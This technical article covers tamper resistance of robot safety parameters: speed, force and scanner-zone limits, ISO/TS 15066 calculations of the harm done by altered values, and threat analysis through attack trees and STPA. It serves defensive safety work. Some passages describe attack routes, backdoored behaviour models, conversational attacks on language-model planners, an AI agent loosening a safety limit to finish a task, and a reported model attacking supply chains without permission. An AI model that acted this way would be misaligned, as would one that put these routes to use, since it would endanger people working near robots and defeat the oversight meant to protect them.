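# Tamper resistance of safety parameters in robots that work near people

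## Safety parameters and how they protect people near robots

A safety parameter is a value stored in a robot's control system that the safety of people nearby depends on. It may limit how fast an arm moves or how hard it presses, or set the distance at which a vehicle must stop for someone in its way. Tamper resistance is the ability to prevent or detect an unauthorised change to such a value, and to stay safe after one. It involves both machine safety, which is mostly concerned with breakdowns and accidents, and computer security, which deals with deliberate interference.

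Robots increasingly work outside fences, so more of the protection for people nearby depends on stored values such as speed limits. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, divide protective measures into intrinsic ones, which need no control equipment, and functional ones, which do. Fences, lightweight arms and soft surfaces are intrinsic, and nobody can alter them through software. A speed limit is functional, so it protects people only while the control system holds the correct value and enforces it.

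### The kinds of robot, and how close people come

Gleirscher and colleagues use an existing scale with four degrees of closeness between person and robot. In encapsulation, a fence surrounds the robot. In coexistence, there is no fence, but person and robot keep to separate areas. In cooperation, they share an area and take turns in it, and in collaboration, both work there at the same time.

The traditional industrial robot is a large, heavy arm, fixed in place, that welds, paints or stacks goods behind a fence. The fence is the main protection for people nearby, and its gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate.

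A cobot is a robot arm for work beside people without a fence. Two methods protect those people. Power and force limiting keeps speed and force low enough that contact stays within set limits, and speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before a person can reach it. A forecast in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* put cobots at just under 10% of industrial robot shipments in 2025 and 16% by 2030. Gleirscher and colleagues found in 2020 that people and robots worked in sequence in most cobot applications, and that many companies fell back on barriers because they lacked good examples to follow. The security firm IOActive, citing a Montreal laboratory, reported in 2017 that the UR5, a small cobot from the Danish maker Universal Robots, could fracture a skull even at slow speeds.

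Mobile robots are driverless vehicles that carry goods through factories and warehouses, so they pass people all day. They rely on brakes and on laser scanners, which measure the distance to nearby people and objects.

Humanoids, which have arms and usually two legs, are the newest robots to work near people. The American maker Agility Robotics kept earlier models of its humanoid Digit behind physical barriers but built the Digit 5 to work near people without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* dated the first deliveries to December 2026, so there is hardly any field experience yet with humanoids outside barriers. The engineering association IEEE (2025) noted that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands stably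 by itself. A humanoid has to keep making small movements to stay balanced, and the dedicated safety standard from ISO, the international standards body, is still a committee draft.

### What the parameters do

A robot arm can hurt someone by striking them or by trapping them against a wall or a machine. Most of a cobot's safety limits address one or both of these hazards. The arm limits in the table follow Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions*. The scanner zones are used mainly on mobile robots, though a fixed scanner can also guard an arm.

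| Safety parameter | What it does |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | Caps the speed of the arm's elbow, of the flange that carries the tool, and of the tool |
| Force limit | Caps the force with which the arm can clamp a person |
| Momentum and power limits | Cap the robot's momentum and the mechanical work it performs |
| Joint limits | Keep each joint within a range of positions and below a set speed |
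| Workspace limits (safety planes) | Set invisible walls that the arm must not cross |
| Tool orientation limit | Restricts the directions in which the tool may point, for example to keep a sharp edge away from people |
| Tool and payload data | Supply the tool's position and the weight it carries, which other limits need for their calculations |
| Stopping time and distance limits | Slow the robot in advance so that it can always stop within the set time or distance |
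| Scanner zones (protective fields) | Mark the area in which the detection of an object triggers a stop |
| Operating mode | Selects automatic or manual operation, each with its own restrictions |
| Emergency-stop and other safety input assignments | Fix which wired input triggers which reaction |

These values depend on one another. The Universal Robots arm slows down before it reaches a safety plane because its controller accounts for braking distance. The arm's speed limit applies at tool positions that the user has defined, so if the real tool is longer than the stored one, its tip can move faster than the controller calculates. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the arm's safety system does not protect the tool or monitor its functioning. This is a problem because the tool or the workpiece is often more dangerous than the arm.

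The operating mode is also a safety parameter, though it looks like a convenience setting. In manual mode, a technician may stand right next to the arm to program it, so that mode has a reduced-speed version. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) on the main robot safety standard, the mode selector should lock in each position, for instance with a removable key, though access codes can be used instead.

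### From the sensor to the stop

A safety function is a machine function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The safety controller is the hardware and software that carry out these functions. Engineers build it to fail safely and assess whether it does. The main controller is the ordinary computer that plans and commands the robot's motion, and the safety design does not rely on it.

The MiR250, a mobile robot from the Danish company MiR, has a robot computer and a separate safety PLC (MiR, 2023). A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a rugged industrial computer, and this one carries out safety functions. The front and rear safety scanners store part of the safety configuration themselves.

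Suppose the robot is driving down an aisle. The main controller has planned the route and commands the wheels, while the safety system selects one of several predefined protective fields according to the robot's speed, as MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes. A faster robot needs more room to stop. When a person steps out from behind a shelf, the scanner measures a distance that falls inside the stored outline of the active field. This triggers a protective stop, which is a stop by a safety function to protect people. The robot comes to rest within the field if its load, its centre of mass and the friction of the floor are within specification. It drives on once the field has been clear for two seconds.

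If the robot exceeds its stored speed limit, the safety system immediately removes power from the motors, and spring-applied brakes engage. This harsher reaction is called a category 0 stop. The robot can also mute its protective fields by design. While they are muted, a separate speed monitor triggers a category 0 stop if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 metres per second.

The main controller plays no part in deciding when to stop for the person. It can halt the robot by pausing a mission, which MiR calls an operational stop, but the safety PLC monitors the protective, emergency and manual stops. If the main controller crashes or an intruder takes control of it, the path from scanner to brakes should therefore still work. That path protects the person only while the stored values are correct, and people enter and inspect those values with ordinary computers. An engineer reads the MiR250's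 safety configuration over the robot's own network, and an integrator sets the limits of a Universal Robots arm on its control panel.

The wiring is also designed so that a failure stops the robot. MiR's *Safeguarded stop interface* describes an input for an extra safety device, with two pins that must both carry 24 volts before the robot can operate. If a wire breaks, the voltage disappears and the robot stops. If only one pin carries the voltage for more than three seconds, the safety PLC registers an error, and someone has to restart the robot.

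Some safety stops keep the motors powered while the robot slows down. In a Universal Robots system, an emergency stop slows the arm under control and then removes power (category 1), while a safeguard stop, triggered by an external protective device, leaves the power on (category 2). Universal Robots cuts power immediately only for faults and exceeded limits. The choice of stop matters more for a humanoid, which may fall on someone if its motors lose power. Agility gave its humanoid Digit a category 1 stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

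Performance levels grade how reliably a safety function works despite faults, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The grade depends on the expected rate of dangerous failures and on the design, for example on whether a second channel still works when one fails. MiR gives personnel detection level d and a rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in 155 years of continuous running. The manual stop button has level b and a rate of 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 27 years. Because the grade doesn't depend on the rate alone, overspeed detection gets only level c, although its rate of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is lower than that of personnel detection.

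The calculation does not account for wrong stored values. If somebody shortens a protective field by half a metre, a level d function will apply the shorter field as reliably as it applied the original.

### Who sets the values

The manufacturer decides which limits exist and supplies the safety controller. For a mobile robot, it may also supply a finished configuration, as MiR does for the MiR250. The manufacturer of an arm usually doesn't know what the arm will be used for, including whether it will carry a foam pad or a blade.

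The integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job, is responsible for most of a cobot's safety parameters. According to IOActive's summary, Universal Robots requires integrators to assess the risks of the whole installation, enter suitable safety settings, set a safety password so that the user will not change those settings, and validate the result. The user is the company that runs the robot, and its staff include operators who have no reason to change the safety settings and technicians who sometimes do.

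A safety password separates people who may operate a robot from people who may change its limits. Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* also describes a safety board with its own password. A password restricts access, but it doesn't ensure that the person who types it has assessed the risk of the new value. ABB's *Product manual* for one of its arms adds a procedure in which a safety technician validates the configuration and signs a report, and the responsible safety user then approves the validation and has the configuration locked. A warning appears if someone runs the arm in automatic mode with the configuration unlocked.

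A checksum is a short number computed from the settings, which changes when the settings change. The MiR250 has five, one for the safety PLC and two for each scanner, and MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists the original values so that an engineer can compare them with those in the robot. According to IOActive, integrators of Universal Robots arms often write the checksum on a note attached to the hardware. If the number on the screen later differs from the note, a technician knows that the settings have changed. Checksums work well for detecting accidental changes but offer little protection against deliberate ones, because anyone can recompute them.

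### What a behaviour model adds

A conventional robot repeats a program that an engineer wrote and can read. A behaviour model is a learned model that chooses the robot's actions or plans. Examples include language models that work as planners, and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* presents an industry example, a learned model that coordinates Digit's whole body. Behaviour models let a robot cope with objects and layouts that nobody programmed it for. The robot's behaviour then depends on a very large set of learned numbers, and reading them does not reveal what it will do next.

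In the usual design, a behaviour model takes over some of the main controller's work by proposing motions, while the safety controller still enforces the limits. A corrupted model therefore cannot drive the arm faster than the stored speed limit, but it can still make the robot do something harmful within the limits, such as hand someone a part that is too hot to hold.

Robot makers are also starting to use learned models in safety functions. Claims Journal reports that Agility's Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down. NVIDIA announced in June 2026 that Agility was building NVIDIA's safety platform into its system for detecting humans. When a stop depends on a learned detector, a change to the detector's weights could matter as much as a change to a scanner zone. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026),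 Daniele Pucci, who heads the humanoid maker, distinguished a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". An engineer cannot infer from a detector's high average accuracy how it will behave after someone has altered it.

### Faults, mistakes and tampering

A cobot's speed limit could end up at twice its correct value because a memory fault corrupted it, an integrator mistyped it, a technician raised it to get more parts out of each shift, or an intruder changed it to cause harm. The person next to the arm faces the same danger in every case, but the causes require different defences.

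Faults occur at rates that engineers can estimate, and two independent channels seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. Review by a second person, as in ABB's procedure, helps against honest mistakes. Tampering, an unauthorised change made maliciously or for convenience, has no comparable failure rate. Someone who changes a value deliberately may change both channels and the record of the old value. Gleirscher and colleagues trace this difference to how safety and security engineers calculate risk. Safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a hazard by its severity, while security engineers start from the threat and the access it has. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while cybersecurity was a less frequent subject.

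Tamper resistance has three parts. Prevention, such as a password, tries to keep unauthorised people and programs from changing a safety parameter. Detection reveals a change that has happened anyway, ideally before the robot next moves. Safe response then puts the robot in a harmless state. For a fixed arm, that usually means standing still without power. A humanoid may need a working controller to reach a harmless state, and the tampering may have affected that controller.

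## What a changed parameter does to a person nearby, by calculation

If somebody doubles a cobot's speed limit, the harm to a person nearby depends on the weight of the arm, the part of the body it hits and whether that person can move away. ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification for cobots, contains two formulas for estimating this. One relates a robot's speed to the force of a collision, and the other gives the distance at which a robot must react to stop before a person reaches it. ISO carried the specification's contact limits over unchanged into ISO 10218-2 in 2025, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

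### The force of a collision

The contact model treats the robot and the person as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is the share of its mass involved in the collision, and m_H is the effective mass of the body part it hits. The spring represents the person's tissue, and its stiffness, k, is the force needed per unit of compression.

Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the person is standing still. The spring compresses, slowing the robot and pushing the body part away, until both move at the same speed v*. At that moment the compression is greatest, and so is the force. If no outside force acts, momentum stays constant, which gives

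v* = v × m_R / (m_R + m_H)

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The spring holds the difference:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. A spring compressed with peak force F stores the energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

F = v √(μk)

Dividing a force limit by √(μk) gives the highest permitted speed. ISO's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the tissue absorbs all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any rebound.

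The specification estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg payload has an effective mass of 15 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest as an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the same stiffness and force limit and doubles the limit to 280 N for a brief impact.

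With these values, μ is 10.9 kg and the permitted speed is 0.54 m/s. If someone raises the speed limit to 1.5 m/s and the arm moves that fast, the peak force is about 780 N, or 2.8 times the permitted force. The energy in the tissue grows with the square of speed, so it rises nearly eightfold, from 1.6 to 12.3 J. The spring compresses by 31 mm instead of 11 mm, and real tissue may no longer behave like a simple spring at that depth.

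A person with their back to a wall cannot recoil, so m_H is treated as infinite and μ equals the robot's full effective mass. Zanella and colleagues recommend using this version of the formula, with the lower limit for sustained contact, wherever the robot could trap someone. The forehead is even more sensitive, with an effective mass of only 4.4 kg, a stiffness of 150 N/mm and a limit of 130 N, which DGUV does not double for brief impacts.

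| Contact with a 15 kg robot | Force limit | Highest permitted speed | Force at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.54 m/s | 783 N |
| Chest, against a wall | 140 N | 0.23 m/s | 919 N |
| Forehead, free to recoil | 130 N | 0.18 m/s | 1,072 N |

The final draft of ISO 10218-2 also had a reduced-speed mode that treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with the contact model, in which a 15 kg robot moving at 0.25 m/s hits the forehead with 179 N.

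Sources also disagree about the robot's mass. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit based on the specification's mass estimate "severely conservative", mainly because the estimate is often far too high. Zanella and colleagues agree that it is often too high, but note that the true effective mass varies with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. In some postures it exceeds the estimate, so the calculated speed limit is too high. The absolute forces in the table are therefore rough, but the effect of a change is more certain, because in this model tripling the speed triples the force whatever the masses are.

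### Where the limits come from

The specification limits both force and pressure, and the two sets of limits have different origins. The pressure limits come from pain tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers until the feeling of pressure turned into pain. According to DGUV, which commissioned the study, each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure.

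The force limits used in the calculations above come from a review of 180 published sources. DGUV describes them as thresholds for injuries below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the level for minor injuries. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from the literature, where the factor is usually greater than two. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF notes that nobody had verified these limits in experiments with people. It has since calculated replacements from tests on more than 100 volunteers. ISO wrote in the 2016 specification that it expected the values to change.

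A force limit alone does not prevent pain. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed aluminium squares of three sizes against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 N with the 7 mm square, 64 N with the 14 mm square and 32 N with the 24 mm square, all below the specification's 150 N limit for the upper arm. Pain thresholds also varied widely among the men, with a standard deviation of 45 N for the 14 mm square. Earlier research that Lucas and colleagues cite found that injury takes about three times as much force as slight pain. For these reasons, the model cannot predict whether 780 N on the chest, though well above the limit, would cause a bruise or a broken rib.

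### What the contact model leaves out

Sharp tools are the most obvious omission, because the formula contains no contact area. The pressure limit at the breastbone is 120 N/cm², or 240 N/cm² for a brief impact. An edge that touches the skin over 0.2 cm² reaches the brief-impact limit at 48 N, if the pressure is even, and a 15 kg robot produces that force at 0.09 m/s. At the supposedly permitted 0.54 m/s, the pressure would be almost six times the limit. Changing the tool orientation limit may therefore do more harm than raising the speed limit from 0.54 to 1.5 m/s.

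The model also doesn't account for the motors. An arm that traps someone against a bench can keep pressing after the impact, and the stored force limit then determines how hard it presses. According to DGUV, the clamping of hands and lower arms determines the safety settings in most applications, and a trapped person must always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

The formula also does not cover impacts from falls. In the chest example at 1.5 m/s, the struck part of the body is moving at 0.41 m/s when the force peaks, and a person who loses their balance may then hit the floor or a machine. The force limit for the head concerns local loading of the skull and forehead. Assessing concussion requires other measures, and Zanella and colleagues mention Head Impact Power, which estimates the power needed to cause injury.

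Measurements on an early UR5 show how much the stiffness of the contact matters. A student at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS), an engineering school in Montreal, drove the arm into a fixed metal force plate before ISO had finished the specification. ÉTS's *Should we fence the arms of Universal Robots?* reports the results:

- With the programmed target far behind the plate, the force peaked at slightly more than 200 N at all speeds. At low speeds the arm took as long as two seconds to trigger a protective stop.
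- With the target only 50 mm behind the plate, the arm at higher speeds struck the plate repeatedly, with up to nearly 1,500 N. It detected no collision and continued until someone pressed the emergency stop.
- In impact tests at 0.5 m/s with payloads of 1 to 5 kg, the highest force was also 1,500 N.

At 0.5 m/s, the contact model gives only 261 N when a 15 kg robot hits a chest that is free to recoil. The same robot would produce 1,500 N against a fixed obstacle only if the contact were 24 times as stiff as the chest, which is plausible for metal against metal. ÉTS cautioned that a standing person would not necessarily receive the same force. It concluded that the UR5 could seriously harm someone but reported nothing about skull fractures, which IOActive mentioned alongside the study.

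### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring depends on distance, so its main safety parameter is the size of the zone in which the robot must react. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the specification's formula for the smallest safe distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

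Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 m/s towards an approaching person, needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification assumes that they walk at 1.6 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
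| S_s | Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance, or how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d and Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m together |
| S | Required distance | 1.19 m |

Suppose someone cuts the zone to 0.5 m. In the best case, the sensor detects the person at the edge of the zone, so the full 0.5 m is available. The person and robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s and cover 0.26 m before braking begins. They meet 0.1 seconds later, when the robot has slowed only to 0.67 m/s. In the worst case, late detection and measurement error use up 0.3 m of the zone, and the robot reaches the person before braking begins, still moving at 1.0 m/s.

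| Stored zone | Robot speed at contact, best case | Robot speed at contact, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 m | Robot has stopped | Robot has stopped |
| 0.89 m | Robot has stopped | 0.54 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.36 m/s | 0.81 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.67 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

A cut of up to 0.3 m only uses up the allowance for late detection and error. The robot would still stop in time in many encounters, so people working nearby might not notice the change.

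If this robot also has an effective mass of 15 kg, a blow to the chest at 0.67 m/s produces about 350 N even if the person has stopped walking. If they are still walking, the relative speed is 2.27 m/s, most of it the person's own, and the model gives almost 1,200 N. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) assumes that a person moves at 2.0 m/s once the distance is below 0.5 m. With its figures the result is a little worse, because the robot is still moving at 0.77 m/s at contact in the best case.

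Each additional 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required distance in this example. Bricher and Müller write that the calculation must use the worst-case response time of every component in the safety function, including the computing time of a learned detector. Slowing the detector therefore has the same effect as shortening the zone, even though the stored distance is unchanged.

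### Payload, tool, boundary and scanner zone

Payload looks less like a safety limit than maximum speed does, but changing it can also make the robot dangerous. If the stored payload in the chest example is zero instead of 5 kg, the robot's calculated effective mass is 10 kg and its calculated speed limit rises to 0.63 m/s. At that speed, the real robot hits with 327 N, 17% above the limit. That is a modest increase, but the controller also uses the payload to calculate the torque needed to hold the arm up. When the ÉTS student attached a 5 kg tool to the UR5 without declaring it and pressed the button for guiding the arm by hand, the arm immediately fell at high speed. ÉTS expected it to jump upwards if the stored payload were too high.

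The effect of a wrong tool length depends on which joint moves. Suppose the stored tool reaches 0.1 m from a wrist joint and the real one reaches 0.3 m. If only the wrist turns, the real tip moves three times as fast as the controller calculates, so a limit of 0.54 m/s allows 1.6 m/s. Less of the arm's mass is moving, which reduces the force of an impact. If the whole arm swings from a shoulder 0.8 m behind the wrist, the tip moves only about 22% faster than calculated, but more of the arm's mass moves with it.

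Moving a boundary can be as serious as raising a speed limit. DGUV advises integrators to use workspace limits to keep the robot away from the head and neck, and a speed chosen for contact with the chest is safe only while those limits are in place. If someone moves the safety plane and the arm hits a worker's forehead at an unchanged 0.54 m/s, the force is 383 N, nearly three times the forehead limit. That is a slightly higher multiple than for the chest at 1.5 m/s.

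A mobile robot's scanner zone has to grow with its speed. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the mobility of robots on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025), but the stopping calculation is the same. If the robot in the separation example drives at 2.0 m/s with equally strong brakes, its braking distance quadruples to 0.6 m and the required zone grows to 2.22 m. If an altered setting leaves the 1.19 m zone active at this speed, the robot can still stop before reaching someone standing still, because it needs only 0.8 m. But if the person is walking towards it, the robot will still be moving at 1.1 m/s when they meet, even in the best case. A test with a stationary object would therefore not reveal the fault.

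Mobile robots are also heavy. Himmelsbach and colleagues give the mass of a standard driverless vehicle as 200 to 1,000 kg. Using the specification's values for the lower leg (a mass of 75 kg, a stiffness of 60 N/mm and a force limit of 260 N for a brief impact), a 200 kg vehicle exceeds the limit at any speed above 0.14 m/s. It therefore has to stop before it reaches a person, so its scanner zones matter more than any force limit.

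### Severity and likelihood

These results assume that the altered value takes effect, but another limit may prevent that. For example, a cobot's momentum limit also slows the arm to reduce the force of impacts, so it may hold the speed down after someone raises the speed limit. The second limit helps less if the same person can change both, and IOActive showed that an intruder could alter a cobot's limits and boundaries together over a network.

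The two formulas estimate how severe the consequences of a change would be, but not how often someone will shorten a scanner zone or raise a speed limit. That depends on who can access the settings, what they would gain by changing them and what obstacles they face.

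## Threat analysis of who can change the settings, and how

Most of the people who could change a robot's safety parameters have a legitimate reason to work with it. Operators stand beside the robot all day, technicians know the safety password, and the integrator chose the original values. A remote intruder must first gain the access these people already have, but can then change the settings on many robots at once.

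### Actors, access and motives

| Actor | Usual access | What they could change | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in a hurry | Control panel, guards and sensors | Operating mode, program speed, a scanner's view | Fewer stops and less waiting |
| Maintenance technician | Safety password, service laptop, cabinet keys | Any safety parameter, and the wiring | Getting a faulty machine running again, or occasionally a grievance |
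| Integrator | Full access during installation, often remote access later | Any safety parameter, and the record of the original values | Reaching the promised output, or avoiding a return visit |
| Remote intruder | Whatever the factory network or a remote maintenance link allows | Programs, displays and, on some robots, safety parameters | Extortion or sabotage |
| Supplier or update channel | Software that customers install on trust | The software of every robot of one model | Usually none, unless an intruder has taken over the channel |
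| Supplier of a model or its training data | The learned weights, or the examples behind them | The robot's choices, including behaviour hidden until a trigger appears | Sabotage |
| AI agent with write access | Configuration tools that its owner has connected | Any value those tools can write | An assigned goal, such as higher output |

A password does not fully prevent one of these actors from using another's rights. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that most systems check a user's identity only at the start of a session, so an operator can use a technician's rights after the technician walks away from the panel or deliberately hands it over. The researchers were investigating continuous identity checks, for example based on the force with which a person guides the arm.

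Outside companies can affect a robot for many years after its installation. Steger, Markis and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, put the service life of industrial equipment at 5 to 20 years, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. Industrial equipment rarely receives patches, and installing them requires the manufacturer's approval or help. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, a component maker may supply a patch only as an executable file, which makes it hard for the integrator to see what else the patch changes.

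Some people can influence a robot without access to its settings. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis of robots that use language models, covers conventional attacks on computers and networks, misleading inputs to perception, and "conversational" threats to the planner. Anyone whose instructions the robot accepts could attempt a conversational attack. An AI agent with write access to the configuration could loosen a limit just to finish a task. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

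After an incident, it may be impossible to tell which actor was responsible. Steger and colleagues found that the cobots they tested logged few or none of the commands that arrived from outside.

### Effects on people

| Effect | What happens to the person nearby | Do stored safety parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Loosened limit | The robot seems normal until it hits too hard or stops too late | Yes |
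| Disabled stop | The robot keeps moving, or restarts while the person expects it to stand still | Sometimes |
| False display of a safe state | The person steps closer because the panel shows a stopped robot | No |
| Deceived sensor | The robot does not react to the person | No |
| Changed program within unchanged limits | The robot moves somewhere unexpected, or carries something else, at a permitted speed | No |
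| Forced stop that injures | The robot stops while clamping someone, drops its load or falls over | No |

Comparing checksums of the safety configuration therefore reveals a loosened limit but misses most of the other effects.

Steger and colleagues produced the first two effects in a pilot factory at TU Wien, a university in Vienna. Testers on the same network as the cobots could load new installation files, which contain the permitted forces and speeds, onto some models. On some they could also acknowledge a safety stop remotely, even after a collision, so the robot could start moving again while someone was still beside it. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a welding cell in which remote acknowledgement would be particularly dangerous. If someone enters the cell during welding, the robot and the welding machine may resume normal operation only after that person has left and acknowledged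 a notice on the panel.

The same paper reproduces a list of five attack classes from the security firm Trend Micro. It links operator injuries to two of them, altering the robot's state and altering the state that the user sees. It lists tampering with the production program only as a cause of defective products. This is too narrow for a robot without a fence, because a changed program can move a tool past someone's face without exceeding the speed limit.

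An attacker may not need to change the program. *Not an Accident* (2026) considers a humanoid robot that carries out tasks for several users. The attacker knows the settings of its safety filter, which is supposed to block unsafe movements, and can try out tasks in a simulation or on a replica. During the attack, the attacker can only submit a task, and cannot alter the filter, deceive the sensors or take over the robot's communications.

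Sensor attacks also do not change the stored values. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid security, attacks on cameras and laser scanners succeed where a physical signal becomes data. The safety controller then applies the correct limits to a false measurement.

Stopping a robot can cause harm, which complicates tamper detection. If a robot stops at every sign of tampering, an intruder can stop it by imitating those signs. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that the response to a suspected compromise must not be worse than the problem.

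### Why failure rates do not carry over

A safety function at performance level d may fail dangerously at a rate between once in ten million hours and once in a million hours. The upper limit is about one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous running. Designers often reach this level with two channels, either of which can stop the robot.

Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and a daily test reveals a failed channel. For both to be out of action, the second has to fail in the time left before the next test, which is 12 hours on average. The rate for two independent failures is

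2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 12 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

In practice, a single cause such as overheating may disable both channels. Engineers allow for this with a common-cause factor, β, the share of failures that affect both. If β is 2%, the rate of shared failures is

0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is about 80 times the rate for independent failures, but still within level d.

An intruder who writes the same wrong value to both channels has in effect raised β to 100%. The channels still agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is also irrelevant, because the attack does not depend on a component failing. An intruder might change every robot in a fleet of 100 in one night, while random failures in the same fleet would be spread over years.

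Analysts disagree about whether to estimate the likelihood of an attack. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the European electrotechnical committee's draft of the standard EN 50742, calls the probability of malicious use unpredictable. Under the draft, assessors can judge the risk only by its impact on functional safety. Steger and colleagues rate probability from 1 to 5 and multiply it by the extent of damage, rated from 0 to 4. With the highest damage rating, changing the probability from 1 to 3 raises the score from 4 to 12. An unlikely serious injury (probability 1, damage 4) scores the same as a fairly likely nuisance (probability 4, damage 1). Such scores can help a factory decide which weakness to fix first, but they are judgements and cannot be compared with a measured failure rate.

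### Attack trees and system-theoretic analysis

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. It is the security counterpart of the fault tree, which engineers use to trace a dangerous failure back to its causes. An OR gate joins alternative steps, and an AND gate joins steps that are all required.

Take a cobot that is to hit someone faster than its original speed limit allows. The limit could change because somebody enters a new value at the panel (P), loads altered settings over the network (N), or alters a backup that a technician later restores (B). The momentum limit must also change (M), since it would otherwise slow the arm, and the change must go unnoticed (U). In logical notation, the goal is

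G = (P or N or B) and M and U

A stronger panel password makes it harder to change the settings at the panel, but an attacker can still change them over the network or through an altered backup that a technician restores. A physical key switch that the controller requires for any new settings blocks changes over the network as well as at the panel, but a technician can still turn the key and restore the altered backup. A reliable comparison with the original values before each start blocks all three routes because it detects changed settings however they were made.

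The tree is less useful for calculating probabilities. If N, M and U were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all three would be one in a million. But someone who can load altered settings over the network can probably change the momentum limit and recompute the checksum in the same session, so the joint probability may be close to 1%.

Gleirscher and colleagues value trees because other people can review them, but say the results depend on the analyst's assumptions and on whether anyone later validates those assumptions. In *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026) propose automating part of this work. They match each lowest-level step in the tree to an entry in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and write it as a logical rule that the attack has a certain effect if certain conditions hold. Software then checks whether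 those conditions hold in a particular robot system, with and without a countermeasure. The work is a research preview, so there is no evidence yet of how well it handles a full factory installation.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that keep a system safe. Its security version, STPA-Sec, uses the same basic steps. As *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes them, the analyst defines the losses to prevent and the vulnerabilities that could lead to them, draws the control loops, looks for unsafe commands, and works out what could cause each one.

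*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applies STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake. One of its safety constraints requires the car to brake within a set time when an object is closer than a set distance. The same constraint suits a mobile robot approaching a person, and its brake command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The command is missing, because someone has shortened the protective field or deceived the scanner.
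- The command comes too late, because someone has overloaded the computer that processes the sensor data.
- The command ends too soon, because someone has removed the two-second wait before the robot drives on.
- The command comes when braking is itself dangerous, for example because a false detection stops the robot abruptly and a tall load falls on someone.

With a shortened field, the robot can hit someone even though every component works as designed. Gleirscher and colleagues consider STPA better at finding such cases than methods that examine one function at a time.

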